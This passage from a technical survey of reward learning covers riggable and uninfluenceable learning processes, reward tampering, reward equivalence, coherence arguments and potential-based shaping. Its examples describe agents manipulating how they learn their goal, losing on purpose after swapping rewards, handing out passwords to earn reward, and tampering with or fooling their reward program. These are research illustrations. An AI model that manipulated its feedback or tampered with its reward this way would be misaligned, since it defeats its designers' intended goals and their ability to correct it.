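If the mother says "banker", the first two environments are equally likely. Their average reward is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 for B and (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0 for D, which is the ordinary banker reward. The values agree, since (14.5 + 5.5)/2 = 10. If the father says "doctor", the second and fourth environments remain, and their average reward is D, with a value of (5.5 − 3.5)/2 = 1. The other two cases work the same way.

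The method works because the shift from the parent the child doesn't ask is zero on average. If the process were riggable, at least one possible question would have a nonzero average shift, and the method would fail.

The resulting goals can be strange. When both parents would say "banker", the equivalent reward includes a penalty for scoring well on the doctor reward, although neither parent asked for one. A simpler alternative keeps B and D and assumes that the parents always agree, as in the first prior. A child who can ask only one question hears "banker" half the time in either case, so it can't tell the two cases apart. The follow-up post *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* shows that these probabilities match whenever the child's process is unriggable.

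### More knowledge or more abilities

The match depends on what the agent knows. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains that processes that are unriggable but influenceable generally stop being unriggable if the agent can get extra information. Suppose a child with the second prior overhears that its mother favours banking and its father medicine. The child is now in the third situation, where it can choose its own reward. Under the equivalent process with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, its reward given the same information would be 0.5B + 0.5D whichever parent it asked.

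Giving an agent new abilities can have a similar effect, even on a process it couldn't influence before. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives users access if they enter the right password. At first it only checks what they type, so it can't affect whether they know the password. The designer then lets it send messages so that it can ask for the password, but this also lets it tell users the password. If it earns reward for granting access after a correct entry, its best policy is to give everyone the password and then let them in. The rule for learning who should have access hasn't changed, but the process is now riggable.

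### Swapping the goal in a chess game

An unriggable process can still let the agent reverse its goal. In an example by Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a game of chess, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards for white and black without swapping the sides, so that it earns reward when its opponent wins.

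The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win each have probability one half whether or not the agent takes this action, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent can win 50% of games when it tries to win and lose 95% when it tries to lose, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.95.

The definition doesn't capture this because it averages over the coin toss. It accounts for how often the agent will have each reward, but not which side the agent will be playing when it has that reward.

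The equivalent uninfluenceable process has the same problem. It makes the same policies optimal, so the agent still swaps the rewards and loses on purpose. The process uses a larger set of environments, including some where the coin would land on heads if the agent left the rewards alone and on tails if it swapped them. The agent's final reward can then be defined as a fact about such an environment, even though swapping the rewards wouldn't affect a real coin. Two processes can therefore lead to identical behaviour even when only one of them matches how the world works.

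### Giving up reward with certainty

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every candidate reward. Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty if another policy is sure to do better under all the candidates. Suppose the child's mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers both rewards by 1.

| Child's choice | Value under the banker reward | Value under the doctor reward | Reward it learns | Its score |
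|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both rewards, but the child asks the mother because this gives it the reward that is easier to earn. The robot that cooks and then goes to the lever makes the same kind of sacrifice. Stopping after cooking would be worth 0.95 instead of 0.8 under the cooking reward, and −0.05 instead of −0.2 under the washing reward.

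An optimal policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. Suppose policy X sacrifices reward with certainty to policy Y. Then for each candidate, there is a threshold above anything X can score and below anything Y can score. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected mixture of candidates and so the same expected threshold. Y's expected score is above this threshold and X's is below it, so X isn't optimal.

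Armstrong and colleagues also prove a converse, that a process is riggable exactly when the designer could make the optimal policy sacrifice reward with certainty by replacing the candidate rewards while keeping the way the process mixes them. For the child, the new banker reward could give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the new doctor reward could give −1 and 0. Asking the father is again better by 1 under both rewards. But asking the mother leads to the banker reward and a score of 1, while asking the father leads to the doctor reward and a score of 0, so the optimal policy asks the mother.

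A riggable process therefore need not cause such a loss with the rewards the designer has chosen. Without the extra penalty for asking the mother, the child's choice doesn't lower its score under either candidate. The theorem shows that the process itself doesn't prevent the loss, so avoiding it depends on the particular rewards.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a small grid. The agent starts one square south of some money, one square north of a stethoscope, one square east of its father and two squares west of its mother. The banker reward gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both rewards subtract 0.1 every turn. A run ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

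The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, each reward has probability one half. The counterfactual agent treats the mother's answer as correct, whether or not it asks her. Armstrong and colleagues use her answer to calculate each agent's true score. They trained both agents with Q-learning, repeating the training 1,000 times for each setup. The augmented state had 36 values, one for each combination of twelve positions and three beliefs. Step-by-step learning suits even the riggable cases here, because collecting either object ends the run, and the agent can't change its reward afterwards.

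| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its nominal score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
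| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know what the mother would say. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and scores 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent can't count the banker reward in full until it has heard her answer, so it takes five turns instead of one. The four extra turns lose 0.4 under both rewards, which is another sacrifice with certainty.

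In the second case, the standard agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them. Without an answer, it counts the money at half its value and gets a nominal score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The correct reward gives nothing for the money, so the agent's true score is −0.1.

The third process is unriggable, but the standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It scores 9.7 or 0.7 by its own measure, for an average of 5.2. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the agent collects the wrong object and its true score is −0.3. Its true average is 0.25 × 9.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother, which lowers its average to 5.0, but it always collects the right object. In the fourth case, the process is uninfluenceable and both agents sensibly ask the father.

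These experiments confirm that a standard learning algorithm can find the policies that the theory predicts. The agents already had a precise model of which answers would change their reward, so the results don't show how readily an agent without such a model would find the same policies.

### Learning from what would have happened

The counterfactual agent uses a method that can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If the agent has to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can't change its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The counterfactual method sets the goal as the reward that the envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that won't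 change what the envelope would have contained if the agent had stayed off.

The designer chooses a fixed default policy. For each environment, the method works out which histories that policy would produce and averages the probabilities that the original process would assign to each reward after those histories. The result depends only on the environment, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires. In the grid, the default policy is to go east three times. This takes the agent to its mother, so the correct reward is whatever she would say.

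The correct answer depends on the default policy, and would be the father's if that policy went west. Armstrong warns in *Reward function learning* that a process can be uninfluenceable and still be bad. Examples include learning what the owner wants and doing the opposite, following an infant's random answer, and never learning anything. The designer still has to choose the right fact for the agent to learn.

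That fact is also hard to define precisely. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can change while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct mistakes later may therefore have to accept some risk of manipulation, and the paper suggests looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable".

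Human feedback makes the problem harder. In the comments on his post, Armstrong argues that when an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns something, the person comes to understand their own preferences better, and the person forms new ones. People need to form new preferences because the ones they have are often incomplete or contradictory, but this also gives the AI a way to manipulate them. A commenter replies that the AI doesn't need to predict how its questions will change people. It could act on its best current guess and update its probabilities so that it never expects a series of questions to shift those probabilities in a particular direction. Armstrong answers that this is his definition of unriggable. The chess example shows that an unriggable process can still leave room for manipulation.

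A designer can also make a riggable process unriggable by adding a correction to the rewards. Suppose an agent keeps reward R if it doesn't ask a question, while asking leads to R or another reward, R′, with equal probability. Asking produces an average of 0.5R + 0.5R′ instead of R. To restore the average to R, the designer adds 0.5R − 0.5R′ whenever the agent asks. If the answer is R, the agent's reward becomes 1.5R − 0.5R′, so it gains from doing badly by R′. If the answer is R′, its reward becomes 0.5R + 0.5R′, so R still counts as much as R′. The correction removes the incentive to shift the average, but the agent no longer pursues the goal the person chose.

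### Reward tampering

The same problem arises when the agent can interfere with the machinery that calculates its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning theory places this machinery outside the agent's environment. In practice, the reward is a value in a computer's memory, and an agent acting in the real world might be able to reach that computer.

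In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended reward from the implemented one, the program that actually gives the agent its reward. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds, but the program at first rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program's settings for rocks and diamonds by stepping on two tiles. An ordinary agent sets both to give positive reward and then collects everything.

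Everitt and his colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams whose arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to control something for the sake of its reward only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward, though the agent won't necessarily use such a path. *MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to a training method in which each action receives only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent's incentive extends only to the immediate state, reward and approval.

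One solution is for the agent to judge every possible future by the reward program it has now. Changing the program would then earn it nothing directly. But if the program changes anyway, the agent may undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later removing them to make room for diamonds. An agent that anticipates this will avoid the user so that its future self keeps the same goal. An agent that plans as if its reward will never change does not avoid the user or touch the tiles. This second design gives the user more control, but the agent may leave itself unable to achieve a goal it receives later. Both results assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends only on the state.

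The other solution is uninfluenceable learning, in which an agent either treats the intended reward as a hidden fact and uses feedback as evidence about it, or uses the counterfactual method. Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to the definition of unriggable. But Armstrong and colleagues confirm that both designs are uninfluenceable in their own, stricter sense.

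Under similar assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is usually helpful, but Everitt and colleagues note that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force. The first design also needs a model of how feedback relates to the intended reward, and the agent can't check that model against data because it never observes the intended reward. If the model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy.

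An agent can also deceive the reward program without changing it. In another version of the example, the program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest camera image, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. A history-based reward helps here because it can depend on how the agent produced the image. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based reward can avoid the problem by rewarding only that policy. In their example, the agent gets a reward only if it goes up, then right, and then stops. But they acknowledge that a designer who knew enough to write this reward would usually find it easier to program the policy directly.

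## The view that equivalence is too easy to be informative

If a designer may choose any reward on histories, every policy is optimal for at least one reward. For example, a reward can be given only for going up, then right, and then stopping, and a similar reward exists for every other behaviour. Knowing that a policy maximises some reward therefore reveals nothing about the policy. On this view, finding an equivalent reward means little unless there are limits on what the reward may depend on.

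### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes the point with a construction that others had used before him. Take any deterministic policy, which may depend on the whole history, and let the reward for action a after history h be

R(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum. Any policy that sometimes behaves differently earns less on average, so only the original behaviour is optimal.

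This assumes that the agent can't change how long a run lasts. Suppose the policy would end the run on its first move, for a return of 1. If the agent carries on instead, it earns 0 for that move. But if the policy never ends the run from there, the agent can follow it and earn 1 at every later step, for a return of 9 at γ = 0.9. A reward of 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it solves the problem.

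For the policy that starts with a and then always switches, Shah's reward is the version of "alternate" that needs only a one-bit record. For a robot that twitches aimlessly on the floor, the reward is effectively a list of the correct twitch for every possible history.

The construction needs histories only if the policy uses memory, since Skalse and colleagues prove that a simple reward on the original state can make any stationary policy optimal. But once the augmented state contains the full history, Shah's reward is simple for every policy. Every deterministic policy is then the only optimal policy for some simple reward, so every context-dependent reward with a deterministic optimal policy has a simple substitute. Having a substitute therefore doesn't distinguish these rewards from one another.

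Coherence arguments, such as those based on the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, hold that an agent does worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people inferred from these arguments that any sufficiently intelligent AI would pursue goals consistently and therefore be dangerous. Shah objects that the twitching robot also maximises an expected utility, so coherence alone can't imply goal-directed behaviour.

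Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. Spending money to end up in the same place looks irrational if only the final location matters, but the traveller may have wanted to visit Paris. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

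### Rewards on final states

The claim that a policy maximises a reward is more informative if the designer can't choose the reward to fit the policy. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) considers only rewards that depend on the final state of a run. The environment is deterministic, the agent always sees the whole state, and the run lasts a fixed number of steps. The policy can depend on the time and the current state. Some policies are then optimal only if every final state gives the same reward, in which case every policy is optimal.

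Suppose a courier has one move left and is at either the east or the west crossroads. From each, the courier can reach the north depot or the south depot. The policy is to go north from the east crossroads and south from the west one. Going north is optimal only if the north depot is worth at least as much as the south depot, and going south is optimal only if the south depot is worth at least as much as the north. For both moves to be optimal, the two depots must have the same value. If they are the only final states, the reward is constant.

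The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the highest final value that the agent can reach from state s at time t. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it always moves to a next state with the highest V. If such a policy chooses A over B in one state and B over A in another at the same time step, then A and B have the same V, so the final states it reaches from A and from B have equal values.

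These equalities can form chains, so if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, all three must be equal. A policy that chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X also forces all three to be equal. If such chains connect all the final states, only a constant reward fits the policy. Otherwise, the designer can group the states that must be equal and give higher values to the groups that the policy chooses over others. For example, if the courier could also reach a third depot from the east crossroads but never goes there, a reward of 1 for the north and south depots and 0 for the third makes the policy optimal.

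The proof depends on paths that merge. If the final state records which crossroads the courier used, there are four final states instead of two. A reward of 1 for reaching the north depot from the east or the south depot from the west, and 0 otherwise, then makes the policy the only optimal one. If every state contains its full history, no two paths merge and the agent never faces the same choice twice. Every policy then fits some non-constant reward on final states, so the theorem doesn't rule out any policy.

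In the comments on the theorem, one reader asks whether the real world is like this. If physical laws preserve all information, a preference never to use one's little finger is equivalent to some immensely complicated preference about air molecules in 2050. The reader considers this a technicality, because as far as anyone can measure, many paths lead to the same result. Even a written record might not distinguish these paths, because an agent that cares only about what a ledger will contain in 2050 can do anything for 25 years and then alter it. If nobody could alter the ledger, the reader would describe the agent as caring about the path it took.

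The theorem also requires the reward to be zero before the end. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a designer who can add rewards at every step can make them large enough to outweigh everything later, so any policy can again be optimal. They conclude that coherence is informative mainly about agents that act now to affect something much later. If an agent makes and carries out long-term plans, its behaviour must approximately maximise some value of those distant results.

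Another reader objects that the theorem assumes what coherence arguments usually try to prove, namely that the agent assigns values to outcomes and maximises them. It would also take a separate argument to show that an advanced AI will care about the distant future or about things that people recognise as resources. Wentworth replies that designers will train systems to use such resources efficiently because people value them and can easily measure their use. This is a plausible reason to expect some goal-directed behaviour, but it is an assumption about how people will build AI and doesn't follow from the theorem.

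### Rewards on states and observations

A reward that depends only on the current state, not the action, also excludes some behaviour. Alex Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), studies which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones for such a reward. A set is optimal in this sense for some reward and discount rate exactly when it consists of the policies that always choose an action with the highest expected reward in the next state, under some other reward on states.

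The agent receives the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so the best action is the one with the highest expected value of the next state, counting all later rewards. Using these values as a new reward turns the long-term problem into a one-step problem. The agent's choices must therefore fit a consistent ranking of next states, or of lotteries over them. If two states offer the same choice between A and B, a reward can't make A the only right choice in one state and B the only right choice in the other.

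Turner has also argued that rewards on observations exclude too much. Imagine that a wise person rates every image an agent's camera could produce, and that these ratings are the reward. A black image might mean it is night or something has gone badly wrong. An image of people dying might be real or fake. Now suppose the agent can bring about either a good situation or a bad one, and the two look identical to the camera throughout. Every reward on images gives them the same return, so any reward that makes the good plan optimal also makes the bad plan optimal.

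The effect of a reward depends partly on what the agent can do, so the designer can't rely only on judging how good each image is. A reward for blue pixels could lead an agent to search for blue objects or to stare at a blue screen forever. A reward on complete histories of the world avoids this problem because it can be 1 for histories that lead to a better world and 0 for the rest.

Turner claims that the problem disappears if the agent sees the full state, the environment is deterministic and there are finitely many states. Some simple reward then makes only a desirable policy optimal. If the reward can depend on the action, the result of Skalse and colleagues implies that such a reward exists even when transitions are random, as long as some deterministic stationary policy is desirable. But the designer has to know such a policy to use their construction.

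Adding a few past images to the reward wouldn't solve the problem in general, although Turner expects more detailed observations to help. He notes that the argument doesn't apply when people judge whole sequences of observations. He no longer endorses the argument, because he now thinks of rewards as a way to shape an agent during training rather than as the agent's goal. But the conclusion about identical images still holds for an agent that maximises its reward perfectly.

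### Whether rewards on histories are too complex

One could also exclude Shah's reward by arguing that no real agent could have such a complicated goal. Suppose an agent receives one of two observations at each step and chooses between two actions. Over twenty steps, a policy must specify an action for each of 2,097,150 possible observation sequences. Most policies have no description much shorter than the full list of actions, which takes one bit per sequence.

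In the discussion of the toy theorem, one reader applies this argument to the history of the universe. The reader estimates that describing a rule-following agent as maximising a utility over such histories would take about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰ bits, more than any physical system could store. Switching to a language in which the utility is short wouldn't help, because defining that language would take about as many bits. The other side replies that even a rock floating through space maximises some strange utility over histories, and that describing the rock takes far fewer bits.

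The second position is stronger when applied to Shah's construction. A program can calculate his reward by running the policy on the history and checking whether the agent's action matches, so the reward's description is only slightly longer than the policy's. A limit on complexity excludes most rewards on histories, but also most policies, for the same reason. It doesn't exclude a robot that always picks the option labelled "A", since that policy and its reward both have very short descriptions.

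Complexity is more informative when the reward's complexity is compared with the policy's. In chess, "1 for a win and 0 otherwise" is much shorter than a description of how to play well, so the reward explains a lot of behaviour concisely. Shah's reward for the same player would have to include the whole method of play. This comparison assumes that the environment is known, because the short reward predicts the moves only together with the rules of chess.

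### Grace's reply

Grace agrees that any behaviour could belong to a coherent agent, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. An argument can show that some behaviours are more likely than others without ruling any out. Coherence also depends on the preferences that produce the behaviour, and an observer may not be able to see those preferences.

In one of Grace's examples, a bot buys someone a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it originally had for $5. An observer could suppose that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently at each step, it has a reason to change.

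Grace expects such changes to leave the agent with similar but less conflicted aims. Suppose an agent is indifferent to trading one red ball for any number of blue balls from ten to fifteen. It is more likely to settle on a fixed exchange rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. With a fixed rate, it wastes less effort and pursues its original aims more effectively. Grace expects similar pressure from designers who want useful systems and from competition between agents.

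The reply assumes that the agent has preferences distinct from its behaviour, that someone can notice and correct conflicts among them, and that the corrections usually preserve the agent's aims. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and points out that humans still make incoherent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

In the discussion under Grace's post, Shah accepts that the argument works for agents that already care about fairly simple things. Grace then distinguishes weak goals, where outcomes sometimes affect the agent's decisions, from strong goals, where the agent pursues outcomes consistently. They agree that coherence can push an agent from weak goals towards strong ones. Shah still doubts whether intelligence alone gives an agent even weak goals.

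Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, makes the more basic objection that nobody has a satisfactory definition of these internal preferences. Grace tentatively identifies them by whether they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes, which again depends on behaviour. If preferences are defined this way, Shah's construction applies to them as well.

Grace's best example against this objection is two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on where to go. The cars behave identically for now, but the second couple's car is more likely to drive off later, so hidden differences can help predict behaviour. The example relies on our already knowing what it means for a person to want something, so it doesn't show how to find such differences in an AI.

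### How much an optimal policy reveals about its environment

Fixing the reward in advance can also make optimality informative about the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an environment with n states and m actions. An observer knows the reward but nothing about the transitions, and so treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely. They prove that learning an optimal policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where one bit is enough to halve the possibilities.

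With four states and three actions, learning which of the 81 deterministic policies is optimal gives 4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3 bits. This is far from enough to describe the environment completely, which takes 36 independent probabilities.

Harwood and colleagues first show that ties between policies have probability zero, so almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. They then show that every policy is equally likely to be optimal. Suppose two policies differ only in state 1, where one takes a and the other takes b. Swapping the effects of a and b in state 1 turns any environment where the first policy is optimal into one where the second is. The swap matches the two groups of environments exactly, so they are equally large. The same argument works for any pair of policies. There are mⁿ policies, so learning which is optimal leaves a fraction 1/mⁿ of the environments, a gain of n log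 m bits.

The reward must depend only on the state and must not be constant. The agent must see the full state and follow a deterministic, memoryless policy. The theorem covers discounted returns, long-run averages and totals over a fixed number of steps, with a minor condition on one-step runs. Relabelling the actions must leave the observer's prior unchanged, but the prior doesn't have to be uniform.

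Shah's reward, by contrast, makes its policy optimal in every environment, so we learn nothing about the transitions from knowing the policy is optimal for it. A reward fixed in advance can be equally uninformative if it depends on actions. For example, a reward of 1 for a and 0 for b makes "always a" optimal everywhere. Harwood and colleagues suggest extending their work to rewards on actions, but this example shows that the same formula can't hold for all such rewards.

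These results don't settle what happens with random policies, policies with memory, hidden states or policies that are only nearly optimal. The theorem also doesn't show how an agent represents its environment internally. The information comes from knowing both the policy and that it is optimal, and an observer who already knew all the transition probabilities would gain none.

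## Whether sharing the best behaviour is enough

The views conflict partly because they use different standards of equivalence. Shah's construction only has to make the right policy optimal, while the larger process of Bacchus and colleagues has to preserve every policy's return. Sharing the best behaviour can be enough, but only if the agent stays in an environment where the two rewards have the same best behaviour and gets close to that behaviour.

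### The door and the alarm

Suppose a robot at each step either opens a door for visitors or waits. The designer wants it to open the door only if the intruder alarm is off. The robot can see the alarm, so the intended reward can be written as a simple reward on the robot's state. The table compares it with two alternatives. The "open the door" reward ignores the alarm. The "light penalty" reward discourages opening the door during an alarm, but far less than the designer intends.

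| Situation and action | Intended | "Open the door" | "Light penalty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm off, open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alarm on, open | −20 | 1 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the alarm is always off in training, each policy earns the same return under all three rewards. For example, at γ = 0.9, opening the door at every step earns 10 and never opening it earns 0. So "open the door" is order equivalent to the intended reward in training, not just optimal-set equivalent.

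The robot then moves to a second building, where the alarm sounds on a random 10% of steps.

| Policy | Intended | "Open the door" | "Light penalty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only when the alarm is off | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Never open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always open | −11 | 10 | 8 |

Under "open the door", the best policy is now to open the door at every step, which has an intended return of −11. The robot optimised perfectly in both buildings. More training in the first building wouldn't have helped, because nothing that happened there depended on the difference between the rewards.

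The light penalty can fail for a different reason. In the second building it has the same optimal policy as the intended reward, so a robot that optimises it perfectly does what the designer wants. But if the robot hasn't yet learned to respond to the alarm and treats all steps alike, always opening the door earns 8 under the light penalty and never opening it earns 0. The robot therefore opens the door every time, although the designer would prefer that it never did. This failure can happen without a change of environment, and more training can fix it.

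Always opening the door falls 1 short of the optimum under the light penalty and 20 short under the intended reward. No policy in this building has a larger ratio between the two shortfalls, so a robot within 0.1 of the best return under the light penalty loses at most 2 under the intended reward. Every substitute has such a bound in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, as long as the state includes everything that both rewards depend on. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and the largest ratio among them sets the bound. It also covers random policies, because their returns are weighted averages of the deterministic ones. A substitute is good enough for an agent that gets sufficiently close to the optimum, but the ratio can be enormous, and the designer may not know how large it is.

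### Changes that are safe in every environment

Two rewards with the same optimal policy can have different optimal policies once the transitions change, even if the robot has already seen every state. Suppose that in a third building the alarm sounds from the start until the robot opens the door, and then stays off. Under the light penalty, opening the door incurs a penalty of 1 and lets the robot earn 1 at every later step, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Under the intended reward, the return is −20 + 9 = −11, so the robot should wait forever. The two rewards therefore have different optimal policies in this building, although they had the same one in the second.

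The changes that never cause this problem, as long as γ stays the same, are positive scaling and the potential shaping of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, derive the cancellation that makes shaping safe. At step t, shaping adds γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ). The return discounts this by γᵗ, so the contribution is

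γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ).

Step 0 contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and step 1 contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The s₁ terms cancel, the s₂ terms cancel when we add step 2, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. With finitely many states, Φ is bounded, so the first term shrinks to zero as n increases, leaving a total of −Φ(s₀).

This calculation doesn't use the transition probabilities or the policy, so it holds for every policy in every environment. It also applies from any later state s, where shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s). The differences in value between actions therefore stay the same, as does the amount by which a policy falls short of the optimum.

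When runs end, the leftover term could change the best policy. Suppose a run ends after two steps, either in a storeroom with Φ = 0 or in an office with Φ = 10. At γ = 0.9, the leftover term gives the office a bonus of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring Φ to be 0 in every state where a run can end.

Toryn Klassen's lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* show what can go wrong when an added reward is not based on a potential. A bicycle moves along a row of states towards a goal with a reward of 100, and each move has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, doing this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the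 row prevent this because they add 3 for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back. A move forward still earns 2, but a move back now earns −4, so the round trip earns −2, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the same problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

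Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are. The shaped agent and the agent with different starting estimates make the same updates throughout. So a designer can use a potential to give the agent hints about where to go, which affect how it learns without changing what is optimal.

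The "open the door" reward and the intended reward differ by 21 when the robot opens the door during an alarm, and are equal otherwise. This difference isn't a shaping term. In the second building, the robot's action doesn't affect the next state, so a shaping term would add the same amount whether the robot opens the door or waits.

### What training leaves undetermined

Within a single known environment, far more changes to the reward preserve the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when each state s can be assigned a number Ψ(s) such that the expected value of R₂ + γΨ(next state) equals Ψ(s) for every action that is optimal under R₁, and is lower for every other action. Ψ(s) is then the optimal value of s under R₂.

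The earlier reward of 0 for approved actions and −1 for all others is the case where Ψ is 0 everywhere. Any other penalties would work, and their sizes need not reflect how bad the actions are. An agent that never takes unapproved actions never receives the penalties, but their relative sizes matter for one that makes mistakes.

The table compares this freedom with what stricter standards allow. The result for the ranking of all policies comes from later work by Skalse and Abate.

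| What two rewards must agree on | Changes that preserve the agreement |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, however bad it makes the others |
| Ranking of all policies in one environment | Scaling, shaping, and moving reward among possible next states without changing the average |
| Ranking of all lotteries over runs in one environment | Scaling, shaping with the same Φ in every starting state, and any change to the reward for moves the agent can never make |
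| Optimal policies in every environment | Scaling and shaping |

The third standard forbids moving reward among next states because this changes the returns of individual runs, even though it leaves every policy's average unchanged. But it still allows any change to the reward for moves that the agent can never make in that environment. Opening the door while the alarm is on is such a move during the robot's training, so even a complete ranking of lotteries over training runs wouldn't distinguish "open the door" from the intended reward. Skalse and colleagues note that in such cases, what a system learns about the unseen states depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

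They also prove that much smaller changes can make a learned reward wrong when a system learns it in one environment and uses it in another, such as a simulation and a real building. Any values can be assigned to the state–action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. For any true reward, there is then a reward that has the same average as the true one for every state–action pair in the first environment, but has the assigned values as its averages for those pairs in the second.

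Suppose that when the robot opens the door, a visitor gets in 90% of the time and the door jams 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 if the visitor gets in and 0 if the door jams. A learned reward of 11.8 for getting in and −97.2 for jamming has the same average:

0.9 × 11.8 − 0.1 × 97.2 = 0.9.

If wear makes the door jam 20% of the time, the average true reward falls to 0.8, while the average learned reward falls to 0.8 × 11.8 − 0.2 × 97.2 = −10, so the robot stops opening the door. The general proof is similar. The designer needs rewards for the possible next states that produce one average under the old probabilities and another under the new ones. This gives two linear equations, which always have a solution when the two probability distributions differ.

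The theorem allows rewards of any size, and the example needs large ones. If the chance of jamming rises only from 10% to 11%, the two learned rewards must be 1,090 apart to produce an average of −10. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the same rise can shift the average by at most 0.02. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes in the transitions, but not against states that never occurred in training.

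Skalse and colleagues note that their result also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can't be shifted between next states. But this restriction helps only if the true reward has the same form. For example, a reward of 0.9 for opening the door is correct on average at first, but it stays at 0.9 even if the door later jams half the time.

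### When two rewards never conflict

One standard between sharing the optimal policies and ranking all policies alike is that the replacement may miss some distinctions between policies but never reverses one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. They prove that if the agent may use any stationary policy, including random ones, two non-trivial simple rewards are unhackable only if they are order equivalent, meaning that they rank all those policies alike.

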